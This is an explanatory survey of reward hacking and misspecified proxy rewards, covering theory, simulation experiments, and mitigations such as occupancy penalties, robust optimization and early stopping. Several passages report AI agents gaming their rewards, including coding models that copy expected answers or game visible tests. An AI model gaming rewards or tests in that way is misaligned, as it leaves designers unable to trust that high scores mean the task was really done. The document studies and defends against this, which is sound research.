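Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the return under one reward function while lowering it under the other. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If we treat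 those frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point in space and each reward increases in one fixed direction. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and any set of policies with volume has room for that step. Restricting attention to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy reward, or nearly deterministic, does not rule this out because those sets also have volume.

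Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all policies alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line. The proof constructs the proxy by adjusting the true reward until two policies tie, so it does not show that the proxy would be easier to measure than the true reward.

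One objection to the definition is that it makes almost every useful proxy hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it "clearly too restrictive" and instead judge a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is "arguably too strict". A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the policies. If the true values of the rooms are 1, 1 and 1.01, a proxy that counts rooms is hackable, although no increase in the count can lower the true return by as much as 0.01. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a very high true return, although Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They suggest that later definitions could ignore reversals below some threshold,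 or weight them by how likely training is to encounter them.

These objections to the definition are valid, but the theorem still means in practice that a designer cannot make a shortened list safe by choosing its entries well if training then searches freely through all policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the protection has to come from limiting the policies or the optimization.

### How far the omitted goals can fall

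The loss from a reversal could be tiny or nearly total. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how large it can become. In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy as far as resources allow.

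"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, it is highest when each is about 7.1 and the other two attributes are 0, which gives a true utility of about 14.1. Setting all four attributes to 5 would give 20.

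If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and increase the proxy, so it would not have finished optimizing.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit, and a version of the office robot shows how they work. Let x be the cleanliness of the floor and y the peace and quiet of the staff, with x + y ≤ 0, so that each extra unit of cleaning costs a unit of quiet. Each attribute has diminishing returns:

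U = 2 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ

The office starts out quiet but dirty, and the designer rewards only x.

| Cleanliness x | Quiet y | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.09 |
| 2 | −2 | −5.52 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.14 |

The proxy improves at every row, and for the first step the staff are better off too. After that the losses grow without end. The theorem needs four premises to get there:

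- The attributes compete for the same resources. If cleaning made no noise, the robot would gain nothing by disturbing anyone.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, whatever level we choose.) Diminishing returns are one way to meet this premise. If utility were simply x + y, it would stay at 0 in every row.
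- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If quiet could not drop below −1, the robot would have to stop at the third row, where the staff are exactly as well off as at the start.
- The robot optimizes the proxy as far as it will go, and nobody revises the proxy in the meantime.

"Without limit" therefore means only that utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Real attributes have minimums. An office can become only so noisy before everybody leaves, so omitting noise does limited harm, while omitting people's safety could do far more. The theorem gives a designer a reason to look first for omitted attributes with a terrible worst case, especially if the robot could gain by sacrificing them.

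Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies by relaxing the premises. One is to require the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in a correctly weighted proxy is a gain in true utility. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because the designer would have to protect a large set of attributes without knowing what is in it.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the office, the designer would reward cleaning until the second row, where another unit of quiet is worth as much as another unit of cleanliness, and then stop. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer intervenes. The robot must also not waste resources, because one that sacrificed a lot of quiet for a trivial gain in cleanliness could do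 great damage between updates. In the model, switching such a robot off at once gives the best guaranteed outcome.

### Nine faulty rewards and agents of different strength

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether such losses appear in training and whether more capable agents cause larger ones. They wrote nine faulty proxies for simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid, and divided the faults into three kinds. A misweighted proxy contains the right features with the wrong weights, as in the room-count example. A proxy with an ontological fault uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as bleach consumption for cleanliness. A proxy with a fault of scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. They have no separate category for omission, and they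 class a pandemic reward that ignores political cost as ontological.

For each proxy they trained neural networks of increasing size and compared proxy reward with true reward.

| Kind of fault | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Misweighting looks like the mildest fault here, but nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish that. The five failures among them also don't show how often ordinary rewards fail.

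The pandemic simulator models infections in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, not the true number of infections, and decides whether to tighten, loosen or maintain five-stage social-distancing rules. The true reward balances health, economic and political considerations, and the proxy leaves out the political ones. Larger networks learned to impose strict rules earlier than smaller networks did, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. But the public could see few signs of infection at that point, so the true reward included a political penalty.

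In the glucose simulator, the agent doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward is based on a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low or high blood sugar, and the true reward is based on the expected cost to the patient, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, and the true reward declined without any sudden change.

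Both results depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. A public health official might defend the early restrictions, and a patient with good insurance might prefer the lower risk. The experiments show what happens to whatever value the proxy omits, but they don't show that the agents' policies were bad.

Besides network size, the paper tested three other measures of capability, each in a single simulation. Longer training on Riverraid, with too small a penalty for jerky movement, first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant while the true reward declined. More testing for infections, which gave the pandemic agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward. The true reward fell in all three cases, but one case per measure is only a rough check.

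The sudden falls, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, worried them more. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one, a controlled car learned to stop on the slip road instead of merging. Extending the trend from smaller networks would have given no warning of these drops. Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far each policy's choices of action differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

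### Capability and gaming in later studies

Pan and colleagues expected gaming to become more pronounced as models grew. Later evidence, mostly from language models that write code, is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. The gap may overstate gaming by weaker models, because a genuine attempt that handles each feature but fails to combine them produces the same result as a program written to game the visible tests.

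In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for explicit cheating, such as copying the expected answers into the program. They found no significant trend across models over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Because their problems stayed the same while the models improved, they could not rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports that possibility, since gaming by the five recent models it tested increased with task difficulty in most of the models and environments.

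A model seems to need some capability to game its evaluator. In the training environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gamed its evaluator only 8% of the time and hardly learned to predict what the evaluator would accept. But the model that learned to predict this best, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, gamed less often (48%) than the other instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that its safety training partly held the behaviour back.

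The kind of training may affect gaming more than model size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling model that had undergone further reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, the rate of gaming was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for the sibling. The review calls this comparison suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale, because studies that compare different models also vary the training, prompts and tasks.

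Differences between the rewards probably explain part of the contrast with Pan and colleagues' results. A correct program passes every visible test, so a model can earn the highest proxy reward by writing one, and a stronger model is more likely to do so. In the pandemic simulator, a policy that gives political cost its proper weight does not earn the highest proxy reward, so better optimization produces policies further from what the designer wanted. Greater capability is therefore most likely to do harm when the reward omits something that conflicts with what it includes.

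### Inverse reward design

Since designers will keep leaving things out, an agent could treat the written reward as evidence of what they want instead of as the definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour there. The reward is therefore much better evidence of what the designer wants in those situations than in others.

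Their method assumes that the reward of a sequence of actions is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on each type of floor. The designer has written weights w̃, and the agent infers the true weights w in four steps:

1. It works out how it would behave in the designer's training environment if it followed w̃, and records the average features of that behaviour, φ̃.
2. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training. The probability of writing w̃ when the true weights are w is then proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where w·φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards.
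3. It reverses this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence: P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w). P(w) is the agent's belief before seeing the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written, so w gains probability only if the written reward does well by comparison with the alternatives.
4. It draws a sample of likely weights and chooses the route whose value is highest under the least favourable weights in the sample.

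Calculating Z(w) exactly is impractical because each possible reward requires solving a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of rewards or, as a shortcut, have the agent infer the weights as if it had watched β expert demonstrations with features φ̃.

Suppose the designer tested the office robot only on tile and carpet, and the robot now encounters a new surface. No behaviour in the test office involved this surface, so its feature count there was zero under every reward the designer might have written. Its weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the robot's belief about that weight does not change, even if the designer wrote a weight of zero for the surface.

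Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for a step on the new surface, and loses 1 point for each step on tile. It can go straight across, with four steps on tile and one on the new surface, or take a detour of nine steps on tile.

| True weight of the new surface | Straight across | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −9 |
| 0 | −4 | −9 |
| +10 | +6 | −9 |

Going straight across has a better average reward than the detour, −4 against −9, so a robot that maximized its expected reward would go straight across despite its uncertainty. A robot that plans for the worst case would take the detour, because its worst case is −9 and the worst case for going straight across is −14. The robot's inference identifies what it is uncertain about, but that uncertainty changes its route only if it also plans cautiously.

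Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test map, 5% of the cells were lava, which the designer had not thought of. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numerical readings per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's reward in these versions was fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target cells, so it could give lava any value, including a high one.

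Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the written reward literally, even in the version where nothing in the readings was labelled as lava. The method also helped in a test of gaming, where two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but only one gave target-like readings for lava. Robots that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while those that used inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors indicated. All methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then based the reward on those labels, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

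The method protects against things that were absent from the training environment, but not against things the designer overlooked there. If the test office had a kitchen and the written reward led the robot to leave it dirty, the robot would take this as evidence that a dirty kitchen is acceptable. The pandemic agent would likewise infer that political cost matters little, because the reward omitted it and led to politically costly behaviour in the simulation it was written for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and does not allow for systematic bias. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which limited the experiments to small worlds with linear rewards.

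Caution can also lose the robot points. If the new surface in the office is harmless, the robot loses 5 points by detouring around it, and if the surface is worth +10, it loses 15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In an office where something is always new, such a robot might clean very little. The researchers suggest that it should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer, who could resolve the uncertainty about the new surface with one answer.

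## Measures that track the task until they are optimized

Rewarding a quantity can produce a useless robot even when the designer measures the quantity exactly and it rises whenever the robot works well. The bleach reward fails in this way. The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1984 essay on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them for control. A more familiar version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks usually reflect how well students know a subject, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without improving the student's knowledge.

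### Twenty litres down the drain

Suppose the office robot uses half a litre of bleach per room.

| Day | Bleach used (proxy reward) | Rooms cleaned (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 litre | 2 |
| Typical | 2 litres | 4 |
| Busy | 3 litres | 6 |
| The robot empties the store cupboard into the drain | 20 litres | 0 |

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between litres and rooms is 1 over the three ordinary days, but −0.71 when the fourth day is included. Both figures are correct because they describe different ranges of behaviour. The designer saw only the ordinary days, but training searches for the most litres from any behaviour it can find, so it selects the behaviour in the fourth row.

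Watching the robot for longer would not have helped, because a thousand ordinary days also give a correlation of 1. But a few exceptions would have lowered it substantially. If the robot had already been emptying the cupboard on one day in 54, the correlation would have been zero. If it had been doing so on one day in a thousand, the correlation would have been about 0.77.

Bleach use correlates with cleaning because cleaning uses up bleach. But the robot can also use up bleach without cleaning, and rewarding it for the litres it uses gives it a reason to do so.

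### A proxy judged against ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues build the range of behaviour into their definition of a proxy. They start from the occupancy measure μ of a policy, which gives the share of its time that the policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted as usual. The average reward of a policy π is then

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

Let π₀ be the base policy, R the true reward and R̃ the proxy reward, with standard deviations σ and σ̃ under the base policy. The correlation r is the average, over the states and actions of the base policy, of

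[(R̃ − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ̃] × [(R − J(π₀, R)) / σ]

R̃ counts as a correlated proxy if r is greater than zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Maximizing that reward also leads to terrible results, but it would be odd to call it hacking. The threshold is the base policy's performance, because a designer whose trained policy does worse would have been better off not training. A proxy can meet this definition and still differ from the true reward by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches, so the definition is much easier to satisfy than the unhackability condition of Skalse and colleagues.

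The threshold also makes the definition narrower than the everyday sense of reward hacking. If the robot normally cleans four rooms a day, a robot that cleans five and then pours 20 litres down the drain is not hacking by this definition, though its designer would probably say it is.

The traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used illustrates the definition. A few autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers where a slip road joins a motorway. The true reward is higher when the average journey time is shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to imitate a standard model of human driving and used it as the base policy. Higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys under that policy, so speed is a correlated proxy.

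An autonomous car trained only to maximize average speed stops on the slip road and stays there. The cars on the motorway can then drive faster because they no longer have to make room for merging traffic. If twenty cars on the motorway were doing 60 km/h and five on the slip road were doing 40, the average would be 56 km/h. If the twenty sped up to 100 and the five stopped, the average would rise to 80. The five stationary cars never finish their journeys, so the true reward keeps falling for as long as the simulation runs. Human drivers hardly ever park on a slip road, so the correlation under ordinary driving did not reveal this problem.

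### How much true reward a proxy gain guarantees

If the trouble comes from leaving the range in which the correlation holds, then a policy that stays near that range should be safer. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound. They measure how far a policy has moved by the chi-squared divergence between its occupancy measure μ and that of the base policy, μ₀:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

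The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically. If the new policy keeps only a fraction p of what the base policy did, in the same proportions as before, the divergence equals 1/p − 1. A policy that keeps half has a divergence of 1, and one that keeps a fifth has a divergence of 4.

Write g for the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations σ̃. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations σ, is then at least

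(1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The proof splits the standardized proxy into r times the standardized true reward plus an error. Under the base policy, the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A policy can raise its proxy reward by doing better at the task or by seeking out situations where the error is positive. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain from the error to √((1 − r²) χ²) for a policy at divergence χ² from the base policy. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

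For a correlation of 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. Suppose training raises the proxy by one standard deviation.

| Divergence χ² | Calculation | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − 0.6 × 1) / 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (1 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 | −0.25 |

For the same improvement in the proxy, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation at divergence 1. At divergence 4 it may have risen or fallen, and the bound only rules out a fall of more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

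The bleach example shows how informative the bound can be. If each day is a single choice and the base policy empties the cupboard on one day in a thousand, the correlation is 0.77. A robot that empties it every day has a divergence of 999 and a proxy gain of 18.1 standard deviations. The bound is then −2.52, and the actual change, from about four rooms a day to none, is −2.44. The bound does not guarantee an improvement despite the large proxy gain, and the largest loss it allows is close to the actual loss.

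The bound depends on the base policy emptying the cupboard one day in a thousand. If the policy never did this, μ₀ would be zero for that action, the formula for χ² would divide by zero, and the theorem would not apply. The correlation is an average over what the base policy does, so the true reward of an action that policy never takes could be anything, whatever the proxy reward is. The bound also gives no guarantee for good actions the base policy never takes, such as a faster way of cleaning.

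### Penalties based on the bound

Maximizing the lower bound amounts to training on

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. At a correlation of 0.8, λ is 0.6σ̃, and at 0.99 it is 0.14σ̃. The base policy has zero divergence from itself and zero gain, so the bound for the best policy under this objective cannot be negative. In theory, training then produces a policy at least as good as the base policy.

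A KL penalty, by contrast, compares only the two policies' choices in each state and ignores which states they reach. In the glucose simulation, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of penalties on action choices has this weakness. There is an environment, for any correlation and any scaling of the penalty, where some policy raises the penalized proxy and lowers the true reward.

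For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of comparison coincide, because the model's answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Chi-squared and KL penalties still differ in how they treat unusual answers. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely as under the base policy contributes log 100, about 4.6, to the KL divergence, but 99 to the chi-squared divergence. (Heavy-tailed reward errors, which the section on capping discusses, can defeat a KL penalty entirely.)

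Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a large simulation, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each one than the base policy does, and they subtract a corresponding penalty from the reward. Training alternates between this network and the policy.

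They tested the penalties in five settings, with five training runs for each penalty and strength. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
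| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | the same penalty | – |

The glucose rewards reverse those in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Here the proxy concerns cost and the true reward concerns the patient's health. The tomato gridworld is a version of the gridworld with the bucket.

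Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every row. Occupancy penalties prevented it, and in the traffic and glucose simulations they achieved roughly 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation they achieved only about a fifth, perhaps because good policies there differ more from the base policy, which imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used. Penalties on actions made almost no difference in the pandemic and glucose simulations. Chi-squared penalties usually worked best, but a KL penalty on occupancy gave the best pandemic result.

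A major practical weakness of these results is that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which designers do not have. Their results for the other strengths show how much a designer could lose by guessing wrong. The next table gives results for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, with its strength expressed as a multiple of σ̃.

| Strength λ/σ̃ | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato gridworld |
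|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93 | 9.04 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55 | 9.16 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −48 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −51 | 8.61 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113 | 7.99 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −73 | 5.86 |

In the traffic task, the best penalty strength was only four times the strength that led to disaster. At a strength of 0.1, the median looks fine, but the standard deviation across runs was about 30, so some runs must have failed. Penalties that were too strong usually did much less harm than penalties that were too weak, which is a reason to err on the strong side.

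A designer who had chosen a strength of 0.2 in advance would have matched or beaten the base policy in all four simulations. Choosing a strength therefore seems less hopeless, although finding this out required the true reward. The formula gives 0.2 as the right strength for a correlation of about 0.98.

The glucose result at strength 1 conflicts with the theory. In theory, that strength is enough for a proxy with any positive correlation, so a perfectly optimized policy should be no worse than the base policy. The trained policy was much worse. The guarantee assumes exact divergences and complete optimization, but in practice a network estimates the divergence and training stops after a fixed number of rounds. Either could explain the result.

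### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same definition of a correlated proxy but treat the unknown true reward more pessimistically. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For any given policy they find the one that gives it the lowest return, and they train the policy to make that lowest return as high as possible. With the true reward's mean and standard deviation under the base policy held fixed, the worst case has an exact formula. In the notation used above, the true gain is at least

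r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This bound is tighter than the previous one because raising the proxy by g already accounts for g² of the divergence, and only the rest can be used to exploit the error. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at divergence 1, but only from −0.25 to −0.24 at divergence 4.

A simple case shows where the 0.8 comes from. Suppose half of the base policy's behaviour scores one standard deviation above average on the proxy and the other half scores one below. A policy that keeps only the upper half, in the same proportions, has a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the upper half must average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in true reward. In the bleach example, the new bound is −2.44, which equals the actual loss.

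A policy trained to handle every reward with the right correlation may be trained to handle absurd ones. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version for designers who can list the features that matter but not their weights. In traffic, these features might be journey time, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst case is then a set of weights, which shows the designer which features the policy is most likely to sacrifice.

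They trained both versions in the same five settings, again with five runs each, except that they left out the version with listed features where it made little sense. As baselines they used the occupancy penalty as Laidlaw and colleagues had implemented it, and the same penalty with much longer training of the network that estimates divergence. Since r is unknown in practice, they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return:

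| Setting | Correlation assumed in training |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 |
| Glucose | 0.9 |
| Tomato gridworld | 0.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 |

This procedure has the advantage of not using the true reward. But the chosen values are settings for the method, not estimates of how good the proxies are, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

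Their policies had better worst-case returns than the occupancy penalty and stayed competitive with it on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since they trained for the worst case. A broader test in the traffic and pandemic simulations is more informative. For each of several correlations, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights consistent with the proxy and scored every policy on all of them. The general version had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The methods' averages were closer together at low correlations, as expected when the proxy contains little information.

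The version with listed features lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the list, while the general version was barely affected. A designer who leaves things out of the reward will probably leave them out of the list too, so the general version seems safer.

Training the divergence network for longer also sharply reduced visits to situations that the base policy never reached. In the original implementation, the network received too few updates to identify these situations accurately, and policies still visited some of them. The worst-case scores exclude episodes with such visits, because the worst possible reward there has no limit, so the scores omit the most dangerous behaviour. Liu and colleagues report separately how often these visits occurred.

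### When to stop

A penalty constrains the policy throughout training. A designer could instead train on the unmodified proxy and stop before the true reward begins to fall. Karwowski and colleagues study when the true reward falls and how to choose the stopping point.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments in small environments of several kinds, including gridworlds, trees and random networks of states. Each experiment used a pair of random reward functions to make a series of proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. Each proxy was then optimized to different degrees, from random behaviour to the best possible policy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell below a peak it had reached earlier. The pattern can therefore occur without being deliberately set up, but the percentage depends on how the rewards were drawn and does not estimate how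 often real proxies fail.

Their explanation uses the geometry of the proof by Skalse and colleagues, in which policies are points and rewards are directions. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving straight towards higher proxy reward also raises the true reward. Eventually the path hits a face of the solid and has to continue along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

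For example, the office robot has nine hours a day to divide between cleaning, pouring bleach away and standing idle. Cleaning uses 4 litres of bleach an hour and pouring uses 5. The proxy reward is the number of litres used, and the true reward is the number of hours spent cleaning.

| Stage of training | Cleaning | Pouring | Idle | Litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, at random | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours | 27 |
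| No idle time left | 4 hours | 5 hours | 0 | 41 |
| Fully optimized | 0 | 9 hours | 0 | 45 |

The robot increases its bleach use fastest by replacing every three idle hours with one hour of cleaning and two of pouring. Cleaning increases until the idle time runs out. After that, the robot can use more bleach only by replacing cleaning with pouring, and it does so until it cleans nothing. The second stage adds only 4 litres, compared with 14 in the first.

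Karwowski and colleagues use that slowdown to decide when to stop optimizing. Their rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The designer divides each improvement in the proxy by how far the policy moved to achieve it, and stops once this rate falls below sin θ times the steepest rate possible. In the example the angle is about 71 degrees, so the threshold is 94% of the steepest rate. The first stage proceeds at the full rate and the second at 19%, so optimization stops after the first stage, with the robot at four hours of cleaning.

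The rule prevented the fall in true reward in all their experiments, but on average it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. In the office, the best point on the training path is four hours of cleaning, but the robot could have cleaned for nine. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for cases where avoiding the fall is essential.

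If the designer sets the limit on the angle too low, the protection can disappear completely. Setting the limit takes more knowledge than measuring a correlation, because the angle depends on all possible behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen. A designer who knew only the three ordinary days in the bleach table would have found a perfect match between litres and rooms, set the angle at zero and never stopped optimizing.

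### Overoptimized reward models

The best-known demonstration of this pattern comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of collecting true scores from people by using a "gold standard" reward function instead. They trained reward models on its outputs, optimized a language model against each one, and tracked the gold-standard score. According to Karwowski and colleagues, that score rose and then fell, and the decline was less pronounced for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

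Later studies adopted the arrangement. In the language model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the base policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion served as the true reward. Optimizing the policy against the small reward model without a penalty lowered its score under the large one from 16.37 to 9.16. The result was again sensitive to the strength of the penalty. With either a chi-squared or a KL penalty at about a third of its best strength, the trained model was worse than the base policy.

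As a further check, another language model compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained model won 52.8% of comparisons in the median run, and between 52.0% and 54.0% in all five. With the KL penalty, the median was 51.5%, but one run won only 11.9%. Switching from KL to chi-squared improves the typical run only slightly, and the main gain is in reliability. Five runs are a small sample for judging how often such a collapse occurs.

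A substitute for the true reward has its own flaws. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the large reward model because they found that, with enough optimization, a policy could hack it too. These experiments show how quickly a weaker measure departs from a stronger one, which may itself have departed from what people want. The models are also very small by current standards.

Other researchers have tried to improve the reward model itself, for example by training several and combining their scores. In Liu and colleagues' language model experiment, such an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward and had a lower worst-case return than their own method. They note that the two approaches can be combined by using a better reward model as the proxy in their method.

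### What a designer can measure beforehand

Designers usually cannot measure the true reward for every training episode, but they can often measure it for a sample. Someone could carefully score a hundred offices that the robot has cleaned in its ordinary way and calculate how well the scores correlate with the proxy. For a learned reward, the usual test of accuracy provides a similar figure. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε, so an error of 5% means a correlation of at least 0.95. During training, the designer can estimate the divergence, compute the bound at intervals and stop trusting the proxy when the bound turns negative.

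The correlation needed depends on how far the policy will move. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, both bounds turn negative once the divergence exceeds 1/(1 − r²), and beyond that the gain no longer rules out a loss.

| Correlation r | Largest divergence | Smallest share of the base policy's behaviour that the new policy may keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 9% |
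| 0.99 | 50.3 | 2% |

A robot that chooses the better half of its usual routines is well within these limits for any correlation above about 0.7. Language models can move much further from their original behavior. If training makes a model always give an answer that previously had a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about a million. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the proxy would then have to rise by 141 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed anything.

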